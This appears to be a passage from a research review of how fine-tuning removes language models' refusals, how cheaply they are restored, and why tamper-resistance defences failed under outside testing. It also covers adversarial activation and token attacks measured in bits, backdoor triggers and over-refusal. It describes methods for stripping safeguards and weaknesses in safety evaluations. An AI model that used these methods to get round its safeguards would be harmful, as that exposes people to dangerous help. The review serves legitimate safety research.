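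A model's ability to recognize harm can weaken when its safety training is undone. Russinovich and colleagues asked Gemma-3-12B to rate the harmfulness of 100 requests from 0 to 9, before and after single-prompt training. The average rating fell from 7.97 to 5.96, and 93 requests received a lower rating. The training may have changed how the model represents harm, or only how it answers questions about it. Training on a harmful prompt, as in this experiment, may also work differently from the training on everyday examples that Guo and colleagues used.

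### Lost refusals and useful help

A model that no longer refuses may still be of little use to someone who wants to do harm. Halloran fine-tuned six models for five passes on 5,000 examples, of which 100 were harmful. The following table gives percentages before and after fine-tuning. Refusals were measured on StrongREJECT, and instruction-following is the IFEval score. False summaries are those that contradicted the dialogue they summarised. The last column is the share of 1,000 requests on which a judge found that the model had helped with a cyberattack.

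| Model | Refusals | False summaries | Instruction-following | Cyberattack help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 99.4 → 24.6 | 34.0 → 67.3 | 86.8 → 54.7 | 67.7 → 97.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.4 → 24.9 | 54.7 → 96.7 | 79.9 → 30.9 | 98.1 → 97.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 80.5 → 50.8 | 30.7 → 78.0 | 54.6 → 27.6 | 93.0 → 93.6 |
| Qwen3-4B (reasoning) | 81.2 → 34.8 | 38.7 → 69.3 | 38.0 → 37.4 | 80.5 → 60.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (reasoning) | 45.4 → 21.7 | 25.3 → 91.3 | 64.3 → 35.9 | 92.7 → 88.1 |
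| Qwen2.5-14B (reasoning) | 39.3 → 28.8 | 22.7 → 50.7 | 73.5 → 31.9 | 59.0 → 82.3 |

After fine-tuning, every model refused less but made more false statements, and half became less helpful for cyberattacks. Halloran did less damage by removing the refusal direction instead. General ability fell by an average of 2.2%, compared with 13.4% after fine-tuning, and help with cyberattacks rose in all six models. A low refusal rate is therefore weak evidence of danger unless the same test also measures what the model can do.

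The measured effect of retraining also depends on which requests are used to test the model. Before any retraining, Llama-3.1-8B refused 98.4% of the requests in StrongREJECT. But the judge found that it had helped with 98.1% of the cyberattack requests, so retraining could make it only slightly less safe on that benchmark.

The measured attack success rate can depend as much on how answers are judged as on the training. After single-prompt training, GPT-OSS-20B had an attack success rate of 96% on HarmBench but 46% on StrongREJECT, whose scoring gives little credit to vague or useless answers. For a version of the model with its refusal direction removed, the rates were 98% and 18%. The benchmarks also contain different requests, so scoring may not explain the whole gap. But a judge that counts every non-refusal as a success will overstate how much usable help an attacker gets.

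Ratings from language-model judges often agree only modestly with people's ratings. Li and colleagues had people rate how evil 200 answers were and found a correlation of about 0.6 with GPT-5.4's ratings. Ratings from two other language models agreed with GPT-5.4's about equally well. Li and colleagues consider this enough agreement to treat the judge as reliable, and it may be enough for comparing averages over hundreds of answers. But measuring a harmful-answer rate requires the judge to decide whether each answer is harmful, and this level of agreement is weak support for those individual decisions.

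## What it costs to restore or protect safety training

A developer can restore a model's refusals of harmful requests after they have been damaged, or protect them beforehand. A repair is measured by the number of training steps or safety examples, usually harmful requests paired with refusals, needed to bring the refusals back. A protection is stronger the more extra training an attacker needs to get past it. Repairs have turned out to need little training, sometimes only a single example. Most protections added after pretraining have failed once testers tuned their attacks.

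### Mixing safety examples into ordinary training

A company that fine-tunes a model can add safety examples to the training data. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, studied which examples to add. They trained Llama 2 7B on 20,000 everyday instructions from Alpaca, plus a selection from a pool of 2,483 safety examples. A classifier sorted the safety examples by whether the request was harmful and whether the answer refused it. In trials with 50 examples of each kind, refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most. A language model also labelled the pool by type of harm, and one of the two best selection methods drew refusals evenly from all the types.

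The table compares this method with random selection. The harm score runs from 0 to 4, and the attack success rate comes from a separate benchmark of prompts written to get around refusals.

| Safety examples added | Harm score, random | Harm score, balanced refusals | Attack success, random | Attack success, balanced refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.37 | 2.37 | about 58% | about 58% |
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
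| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Careful selection saves a modest number of examples. By interpolation, it takes about 205 randomly selected examples to match the harm score of 150 balanced refusals, and at 500 examples the difference between the two methods is within the reported error. The paper's abstract reports a 41% reduction in harm from 0.05% additional data. The 0.05% figure appears to be ten times too low, because the 41% matches a result with 100 added examples, which is 0.5% of 20,000.

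Adding many safety examples also causes over-refusal, in which a model rejects harmless requests that sound dangerous. One test question was how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. Pham and colleagues found that over-refusal rose noticeably with the number of safety examples, while the reductions in harm became smaller. Evaluations of safety repairs should therefore include an over-refusal rate, since a model that refuses everything gets a perfect harm score.

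### Repair with ten examples, or one

Repairing a model after the damage can take far fewer examples. Guo and colleagues raised harmful-answer rates to between 60% and 86% by training on 100 everyday examples, then brought them back to zero with ten safety examples. Fifty safety examples were enough to undo the harmful answers caused by 5,000 everyday examples. The repair restored refusals but not the general ability that the everyday examples had also reduced. One copy of Llama-3.1-8B had fallen from 66% to 31% on MMLU, and the repair raised its score by only two points.

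Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, used a single example, a question about bypassing security checks with a two-sentence refusal. They trained damaged models on it for ten passes. The harmful-answer rates were:

| Model | Original | After 100 harmful examples | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

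After the repair, Mistral and Qwen answered slightly fewer harmful requests than they had originally, though Mistral still answered about one in six. Zhang and colleagues also repaired GPT-4.1, whose rate had risen from zero to 12.4% after training on database queries. They used ten examples because OpenAI's fine-tuning service does not accept fewer.

As with attacks that use ten examples, the number of examples understates the input, because the model saw the one example ten times and an algorithm had selected it from 256 candidates. But selection mattered less than this might suggest. On a Llama-2-7B-Chat model with a harmful-answer rate of 95.2%, training on a single refusal of a general request reduced the rate to 0.3% or less, and training on a single refusal about a particular topic reduced it to between 0.6% and 16.4%. The search also doesn't have to be repeated each time, since Zhang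 and colleagues used the same example in all their main experiments.

Pham and colleagues needed hundreds of safety examples partly because they were mixed with 20,000 others during training. A separate repair trains only on safety examples. Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches on a Llama-2-7B-Chat model that gave harmful answers 15.4% of the time after training on database queries. Lisa, a method that adds safety data during fine-tuning, reduced the rate to 12.0% and took an extra 0.20 GPU-hours. The one-example repair reduced it to zero and took 0.02 GPU-hours. Using more examples in the repair barely changed safety and noticeably lowered accuracy on the database task.

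Zhang and colleagues explain why safety training is so easy to restore by looking at how a safety example changes the weights. In Llama-3.1-8B, 20 directions accounted for 92% of the change, measured by its squared size, and different refusals produced similar changes. Training on one refusal can therefore have much of the same effect as training on many. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) offers another possible reason. It compares how a model's loss varies around its weights before and after fine-tuning, and reports a difference of 1.46% for harmful content and 20.37% for general data. This suggests that fine-tuning leaves much of the safety training's structure in place, but the comparison covers only a few of the billions of directions in which the weights can change.

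Repair also works on emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow training. Wang and colleagues reversed it by fine-tuning on small amounts of benign data, even when the data was unrelated to alignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) returned misaligned open models to nearly their original rates of misalignment by steering single internal features, though the effect lasts only while the steering is applied.

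### How far a repair reaches

A single example of refusing a question about computer security restored refusals across many kinds of harmful request. This repair worked even when the harmful training data had included the same question with a harmful answer. Zhang and colleagues also tested it on models they had trained to misbehave after a hidden trigger. With the trigger present, the repair lowered the rate of harmful answers from 92.7% to zero on Llama and to 10.6% on Qwen.

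These tests mostly used direct requests. The main results of Guo and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues do not cover long conversations, tasks with software tools, or prompts written to get around a repaired model's refusals. They also do not measure how often a repaired model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. Even for direct requests, a model that gives no harmful answers to 330 requests could have a true rate as high as 0.9% on similar requests, at 95% confidence.

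A repaired model may also be easy to damage again. Guo and colleagues gave Llama extra safety training, but later fine-tuning on 100 everyday examples still damaged its safety. A company that fine-tunes a model regularly should therefore expect to test it, and perhaps repair it, after every round.

### Training a model to resist retraining

Whoever fine-tunes a model can also change the training method. Guo and colleagues tested ASAM, which favours weights where small changes have little effect on the loss. With 100 everyday examples, ASAM lowered Qwen's harmful-answer rate from 63.6% to 32.7%, but Llama's only from 75.4% to 63.3%. With 5,000 examples, Qwen's rate was no lower with ASAM than without it.

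A developer who publishes a model's weights cannot make anyone use such a method or repair the model afterwards, so the protection has to be built into the weights. TAR, a method by Tamirisa and colleagues, simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that those attacks fail. Other methods disrupt the activations that harmful requests produce.

Developers of these methods have often claimed much more resistance than outside testers found. According to a review cited in *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the original papers often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps (single updates to the weights), while outside testers put the best result at several hundred. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites two earlier evaluations in which TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and also damaged the model's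 fluency and unrelated abilities.

Hossain and colleagues built a common test for such claims. They tested 21 open models, five of them with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. For each combination of model and tampering method, an automatic search tried 40 sets of attack settings. It kept the one that produced the most harm while lowering the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by at most 10%. They measured harm with the StrongREJECT score, which here runs from 0 to 1.

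Every model had a StrongREJECT harm score above 0.74 under at least one attack. TAR lowered the highest harm score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.88 to 0.76, but the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, against 0.45 for the ordinary version. About eight percentage points of that gap came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Because vague replies get lower StrongREJECT scores, part of TAR's reduction in harm score may be due to the model's lower ability rather than resistance to attack.

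The team also ran its own tests of seven defences on three models, and none of the defences withstood all the attacks. On two of the models, four of the defences changed the average score under malicious attacks by at most 0.04 compared with no defence. In a smaller set of tests, larger models were no safer. After training on 64 harmful examples, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

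These scores measure how much harm an attacker can cause within a given budget. They can't be used to calculate how many training steps each defence adds, because that would require knowing the smallest budget that works.

### Leaving the dangerous material out

Undoing refusals takes little effort when the model already has the dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tried to stop models from acquiring it. They filtered out documents on biology that could be relevant to weapons, then pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. A keyword search approved most documents because they contained fewer than two listed terms. The two-stage version of the filter used a small classifier to check the remaining documents, while the strictest version removed them all, about 8% of the main collection. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the researchers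 saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

They then fine-tuned the filtered models on text from the missing field. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the earlier defences in the comparison withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the field, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles activations on harmful topics.

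The test stopped at 10,000 steps, so it does not show how many steps would be enough. It took only about 17 hours on two GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more, and suggest that getting good training data may be the real obstacle. Their dataset, others from the same project and their tests together cost more than $200,000 to make. For a filtered model, the cost of expert-written data may therefore be a better measure of protection than the number of steps.

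Filtered models can still use information in their prompts. They performed well on biology questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking reduced this ability, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with such a passage. Filtering may also work better for facts than for tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from another team that had filtered out toxic and other harmful text, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones.

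The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before releasing its weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives results from the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and the earlier Kimi K3 solved 33.3%. The released version failed twice as many tasks as the uncut one (19% against 9.5%) but kept most of its hacking ability.

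*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed security data from mid-training, which follows the main pretraining, and from reinforcement learning. The new model shares its base with K3, so it would have kept whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) adds that the company kept the general coding skills, which are also useful for hacking.

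The drop from 90.5% to 81% measures how much ability the model lost, but the published scores don't show whether restoring it would take very little training or a great deal. To find out, a tester would have to fine-tune the released model on security data and record how many examples or steps bring its score back to 90.5%.

### Tests that flatter a safeguard

A weak attack can make a poor defence look effective. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against an attack limited to 64 training steps, with harmful examples making up 2% of the data. On Qwen3-8B, Booster lowered the harm score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, every defended model in the same experiment scored at least 0.82. Even an attack with plenty of data can fail if its settings suit a different model, so testers need to tune the attack separately for each defence.

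Too few runs can also mislead, because fine-tuning results depend on the random seed, which affects the order of the examples, among other things. If an attack succeeds in half of all runs, two runs will both fail a quarter of the time, but five will all fail only about 3% of the time. Guo and colleagues used two seeds, and O'Brien and colleagues ran their fine-tuning attack four times. Pham and colleagues ran some of their selection methods only once with each number of safety examples. One method had a harm score of 1.39 with 100 examples and a slightly worse 1.44 with 150, but the difference is probably noise.

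Testers also need to distinguish a model that has stopped refusing from one that has regained knowledge. When Hossain and colleagues removed the limit on how much ability the model could lose, the settings that maximised harm cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%, so its compliance was weak evidence of danger. Compliance is even weaker evidence for a model with filtered training data, because it may never have learned the facts.

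A model could improve its score on a knowledge test by learning how the test is written. On the four-option biology benchmark that O'Brien and colleagues started from, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They removed questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, and also used a version in which the model scored each answer without seeing the others.

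### Comparing damage with repair

The number of examples needed for damage and for repair can be compared directly only when the model, the test requests and the judge are the same. Two of the studies allow this:

| Study | Models | Training that caused the damage | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | 100 everyday examples | 10 safety examples |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | 5,000 everyday examples | 50 safety examples |
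| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 10, 100 or 1,000 harmful examples | 1 safety example, ten passes |

Repairing safety training took fewer examples than damaging it in every case, but the ratios are weak evidence of which is inherently easier. Zhang and colleagues' ratio ranges from 10 to 1,000 only because some runs used more harmful examples with the same repair. Neither team searched for the smallest amount of training that would cause the damage. Russinovich and colleagues' single-prompt result can't be compared with the one-example repair because the two studies used different models and different kinds of training.

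## Counting prompts, activations and training data in bits

A ten-token prompt, ten training examples and a steering vector at a relative strength of 0.3 are measured in different units, so their sizes can't be compared directly. With the log-odds formula, a tester can calculate how much steering strength would replace a given number of examples in the prompt, but only after fitting the formula to one model and one behaviour. Bits are a more general unit, because picking one option out of 2ⁿ takes n bits whether the options are words, vectors or datasets.

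A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits, so a ten-token prompt takes about 156 bits. A steering vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes 65,536 bits. Choosing one of 32 strengths adds five more. But a short script that computes the vector from a few prompts could take far fewer bits than the vector, so the count depends on how the experimenter describes the input.

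Researchers have measured, in bits, how much input it takes to make a model produce one exact string and how much it takes to make a model good at a task.

### Forcing an exact string

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how long a string an attacker can dictate by changing activations. The attacker controls the activations of the first a tokens, just after the model has turned those tokens into vectors, and can add anything to them. The target is a string of random tokens. An optimiser adjusts the added vectors for up to 300 steps, and the attack succeeds if greedy decoding then produces the whole string. Longer targets fail more often, and t_max is the length at which half of the attacks succeed. Fort's scaling law is

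t_max = κ·a, where κ = d·p / (χ·log₂ V).

- κ is the number of output tokens that one token's activations can dictate.
- d is the number of activations per token, and p is the number of bits that store each one.
- V is the vocabulary size, so log₂ V is the number of bits in one output token.
- χ is the number of input bits the attacker has to control for each output bit.

If a model's activations have d = 512 dimensions at p = 16 bits each, one token's activations hold 512 × 16 = 8,192 bits. With a vocabulary of V = 50,000 tokens, each output token carries log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits. If it takes χ = 22 bits of activations to control one bit of output, then κ = 8,192 / (22 × 15.6) ≈ 24, so setting a single token's activations can determine about 24 output tokens.

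The formula for κ is bookkeeping, since Fort measures κ and calculates χ from it. The claim that could turn out to be wrong is that χ is about the same for every model. The results were:

| Model | Parameters | d | κ | χ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 33 million | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |
| Pythia | 70 million | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia | 160 million | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia | 410 million | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
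| Phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |

Fort's abstract gives a range of about 16 to 25 input bits per output bit across two orders of magnitude in model size. That range describes the Pythia family (where the lowest value is 15), but the other three models needed 27 to 49. Phi-1 and the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia have activation vectors of the same length, yet one token's activations controlled three times as many output tokens in Pythia as in Phi-1.

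The evidence that t_max grows in proportion to the amount of input is stronger. On the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia, Fort let the attacker change only a fraction f of the activations, or required the same added vectors to work on n different contexts and targets. The results fitted t_max = κ·f·a/n, so halving the controlled activations had about the same effect as doubling the number of targets. In the smallest Pythia, the attack was just as strong with up to 100 other tokens between the controlled activations and the target. With 2,000 tokens in between, one token's activations still determined about eight output tokens.

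Fort put no limit on the length of the added vectors, so the bit counts don't show whether an attack would work at the much smaller strengths that keep steered text coherent.

### Eight input tokens for one output token

Fort also attacked the smallest Pythia by replacing tokens. The search went through the positions one at a time, tried every token in the vocabulary at each, and kept the best. For half of the attacks to succeed, it had to replace about 12 tokens when the target was one random token, 17 when it was two and 33 when it was four. Fort's weighted average is about eight input tokens per output token. The 12-token figure is roughly in line with the result of Bhargava and colleagues, who reached 46% of random one-token targets on a much larger model with at most ten tokens.

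Input and output tokens come from the same vocabulary, so eight input tokens per output token is also eight input bits per output bit. The exact values of χ are 8.3 for tokens and 21.7 for activations. Fort's introduction describes the two attacks as within a factor of 2 of each other, but Fort gives the factor as 2.6 in a later table, which matches these values.

The smaller factor would be correct if the model used only about 12 of the 16 bits in each activation, and if it used only six, the two attacks would be equal. Fort thinks it very likely that the model uses fewer than 16, but did not measure how many. If it uses all 16, the factor is 2.6, or possibly higher, because the token search never revised its earlier choices and a better search might find shorter attacks.

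The activation attack needs more input bits but far less searching. Finding 12 replacement tokens by this method takes about 600,000 model evaluations, while optimising the activations takes at most 300 steps.

### Predictable text takes fewer bits

Fort's targets were random, so every output token counted as the full 15.6 bits. Ordinary text is partly predictable, so the input has to supply only the information the model can't predict.

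Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, trained one input vector for each text they wanted a model to reproduce. With this vector, Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce up to 1,568 tokens from a book but only 792 tokens of randomly chosen words. They required the model to predict 99% of tokens correctly, given the true text before each one. On average, the vector removed 4,866 bits of uncertainty about the text for books and 4,541 bits for random words. Its capacity in bits was therefore nearly the same for both kinds of text, although the number of tokens differed by a factor of about two.

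Each of Llama-3.1-8B's input vectors has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each, which is 13 to 14 input bits per output bit. The same calculation gives about 15 for the smallest Llama that Kuratov and colleagues tested. It gives 30 for the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia with random words, while Fort found 16 for a Pythia of the same size. Kuratov and colleagues measured an average reduction in uncertainty, while Fort required an exact string half the time, so the ratio depends on the definition of control as well as on the model.

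### The shortest program that does the job

A vector that dictates one string in one context is of little use to a developer who wants good answers to thousands of different questions. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, count the bits for that purpose. A task T consists of a distribution of inputs and a rule for scoring answers. Its complexity at a score δ is the length of the shortest program P that reaches that score:

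C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }.

C(T_δ | θ) is the same quantity when the program can also use a model with weights θ, which don't count towards the program's length. To answer grade-school mathematics questions with 90% accuracy without a model, the program would have to contain everything needed to understand the questions and work out the answers, so it would presumably be very long. With a model, it only has to contain whatever gets the model to reach that accuracy.

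The definition makes precise the superficial alignment hypothesis, which other researchers proposed in 2023. The hypothesis is that a language model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use. People had argued for it by pointing to how few examples, trained weights or prompt tokens a model needs, but these arguments were hard to compare. Vergara-Browne and colleagues restate the hypothesis as the claim that many tasks with high complexity have low complexity given a pretrained model. They don't set a threshold for low complexity because they see no principled way to choose one.

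They turn each way of adapting a model into a Python program:

- For a prompt, the program stores a few worked examples in compressed form, sometimes with an explanation of the task. It decompresses them and puts them in front of every question.
- For training data, the program stores compressed examples. It decompresses one batch at a time, trains the model on it, and uses the trained model to answer the questions.
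- For adapter weights, the small set of extra weights that LoRA trains, the program stores the finished weights and attaches them to the model.

The compression method is arithmetic coding, which uses the model's own predictions. A token the model gives a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and one it gives a probability of 1/1,000 takes about ten. A 100-token example that averages one bit per token adds 100 bits to the program, compared with about 1,560 if each token were stored separately. Adapter weights take 16 bits each, or fewer with a variant of LoRA that learns how precisely to store them.

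The program also includes its script, which takes between 2,080 and 8,376 bits depending on the method. Standard software libraries don't count toward the length. Changing the programming language or the list of excluded libraries would change every length by at most a fixed amount, which could matter a great deal for a program of 4,000 bits but hardly matters for one of a million.

### What a few hundred bytes can do

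Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested three models that had completed only the main stage of pretraining. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the models initially scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the score of the largest model, OLMo3-32B, to 72.2%. A program of 3,992 bits raised OLMo3-7B's score for translating English into French from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

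That mathematics program is about half as long as the 8,192 bits that Fort's attacker controls to make the model output 24 random tokens. The input has to supply all of the random tokens because they are not in the model, whereas most of what is needed to solve the mathematics problems seems to be there already.

At least 2,080 of the 4,358 bits are script, so the task-specific part is at most 2,278 bits. But some of the gain in accuracy may have come from learning the test's format, since a pretrained model given only the question may be able to solve it and still not give its answer in the expected form.

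Further gains took much longer programs. OLMo3-32B reached 78.4% with about 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes), so gaining another six percentage points took a program roughly 275 times as long. Even the longest programs tested improved little on that. Prompts generally gave the best results at the shortest lengths, compressed training data at intermediate lengths, and adapter weights at the longest.

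Post-training greatly shortened the programs the models needed. The pretrained OLMo3-7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K and 25 million on IFEval, which tests instruction-following. The pretrained SmolLM3, a smaller model, needed about 50 billion bits (more than six gigabytes) before its GSM8K score stopped rising. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits added little for either model.

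Part of this effect may be specific to these tests, because the developers of both models had included data for GSM8K and IFEval in the later stages of training. This in effect moved the program's contents into the weights, where they don't add to the bit count. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on translation and on a test of logical inference.

All these lengths are upper limits. No procedure can calculate task complexity exactly for every task, so a shorter program may always exist. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to shorten their programs by storing a few training examples together with weights that set how much each batch counts, but this did not improve the results. They could not tell whether their programs were already close to the shortest possible or the method was poor.

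The lengths also leave out the search for a program. The adapters for mathematics were trained on 395,000 examples, but only the resulting weights count toward their length. A program with eight training examples is short even if someone had to try thousands of sets to find those eight.

### Sixteen bits per weight is too many

Counting 16 bits for every adapter weight probably overstates how long the longest programs need to be. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained adapters to memorise strings of random tokens, each containing exactly 704 bits. If a trained model needed only 200 bits to encode a string, the adapter had stored the other 504. On a small model, LoRA adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained weight, depending on their size and on which parts of the network they changed. The smallest possible LoRA adapters on two Qwen2.5 models stored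 2.0 to 2.5 bits per weight, and that figure was still rising when training stopped.

These are capacities for random data. *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning* (David, Caillon and Allauzen, 2026) examines how far an adapter can be compressed before it loses the behaviour it learned. Its measure, R*, is the size of the smallest compressed adapter that keeps 90% of the improvement from fine-tuning. For a Mistral-7B adapter trained on mathematics, a simple compression method kept 86% of the improvement at about one bit per weight. An adapter stored this way would be roughly a sixteenth of the length that Vergara-Browne and colleagues count at full precision.

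The error that compression introduces into the weights does not reliably predict its effect on behaviour. At the same size, a method designed to minimise this error did slightly better on it than the simple method (0.54 compared with 0.56) but kept only 3% of the improvement. It had saved space by deleting small rows of weights that the improvement depended on.

R* also depends on the model. When David and colleagues trained several models on the same three datasets, the dataset that took the most bits was not the same for every model. A figure measured on one model therefore can't be used for another.

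Removing bits from an adapter can even improve the model. David and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems that had correct final answers but worked solutions taken from other problems. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 77.6% to 23.7%. Heavily compressing the adapter raised it to 82.9%, higher than before training. Much of this recovery occurred because compression shrank an update that was too large, so the full adapter's size partly reflected damage to the model.

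### Thirteen trained numbers

Ordinary LoRA can't produce a very short program. On Llama 3 8B, LoRA's smallest setting trains about 3 million weights, or 48 million bits at 16 bits each. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduces TinyLoRA, which can produce a much shorter one. It trains a short list of numbers, which fixed random matrices turn into changes to weights throughout the network. All the layers can share the same list, so the list can be as short as one number.

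Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K by reinforcement learning, rewarding each answer that was exactly right. Training 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. Supervised training on worked solutions reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120.

Morris and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in what each training signal leads the model to store. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per answer, and all of it concerns the task. A worked solution carries many more bits, including its wording, with nothing to mark which ones matter. Tan and colleagues have direct evidence for part of this. They trained adapters to the same accuracy on three-digit addition and found that supervised training stored about three times as much information about the particular examples as reinforcement learning. When some training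 answers contained a secret two-digit number, supervised training stored 92% of the secret's bits and reinforcement learning stored none, because the model rarely or never produced such secrets.

The size of the improvement depends on the starting score. The paper's main text gives the untrained model 76% on GSM8K, but one of its tables gives 88.2%, a figure from another study. From the higher baseline, training 13 numbers added less than four percentage points. The same table has more convincing evidence from six mathematics benchmarks, where the average score was 40.3% without training, 50.1% with 13 trained numbers and 55.2% with all 7.6 billion weights trained. Training 13 numbers therefore gave about two thirds of the improvement from training all the weights.

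The result may not extend far beyond this setting, because the experiments covered only mathematics and used models that had already learned to follow instructions. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models, which may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models needed fewer trained parameters to come within 5% of the performance of full training. Morris and colleagues expect that training a handful of parameters may be enough for many tasks in trillion-parameter models, but they tested nothing near that size.

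Training a few parameters can have a large effect outside mathematics too. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. The pattern held across several task types and model families.

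These experiments suggest that the methods Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried explain why adapter weights did best only at the longest program lengths. Thirteen numbers at 16 bits each take 208 bits, much less than the script needed to load them, but finding them took much more work. Morris and colleagues' model wrote four answers to each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes, or 90,000 answers in one training run, and they repeated the training at seven learning rates.

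### Eliciting an ability or teaching it

If 26 bytes can bring out an ability, the model must already have had most of it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much a model learns from its training data. In its thought experiment, Alice wants Bob to have her fine-tuned model. Both have the original model and the training questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends them one at a time, using the current model's predictions to compress each answer. They both train their copies on each answer after she sends it, so Bob ends up with the same fine-tuned model as Alice.

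The excess description length is the number of bits Alice sent minus the number that the finished model would need for the same number of new answers. The difference is what the model absorbed:

EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − n·L,

where ℓᵢ is the number of bits for the i-th answer, n is the number of answers, and L is the finished model's average for new ones.

Suppose the answers are yes or no, and sending each one takes one bit with an untrained model. After ten examples the model has learned the task, and each answer takes only 0.1 bits. Sending 100 answers during training therefore takes 10 + 9 = 19 bits. Sending another 100 with the trained model would take 10 bits, so the EDL is the difference, 9 bits. If the model had learned the task only after 5,000 examples, the EDL would be 4,500 bits. If the answers were coin flips, each would take one bit before and after training, and the EDL would be zero for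 any number of examples.

A large improvement with a small EDL suggests that training elicited an ability the model already had, while a large EDL suggests that training taught a new one. *Bits That Count* (2026) applies the measure to tasks such as arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. Eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and often took only a few bits from a single example. In controlled experiments, the difference depended on whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

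An ordinary test before fine-tuning can't distinguish a hidden ability from a missing one, because models with and without the ability can get the same score. Donoway and colleagues point out that people with few resources may be able to elicit an ability, which takes less information than teaching one.

### Applying the measure to dangerous tasks

All the tasks in these experiments were harmless. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using task complexity to assess the release of a model's weights as well. The information a model contains about a task is

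I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ).

If a dangerous task took a program of 10 million bits without the model and 50,000 bits with it, the model would supply 9.95 million bits. If the difference were close to zero, releasing the weights would not make the task easier.

Nobody has a good way to measure the first term, because that requires finding the shortest program that does the task without any pretrained model. Experiments give only upper limits for both terms, and the difference between two upper limits can be too high or too low. The comparison with no model is also unrealistic, because an attacker can already download other models. It would be more informative to let both programs use public models and measure how much adding the new model shortens the program.

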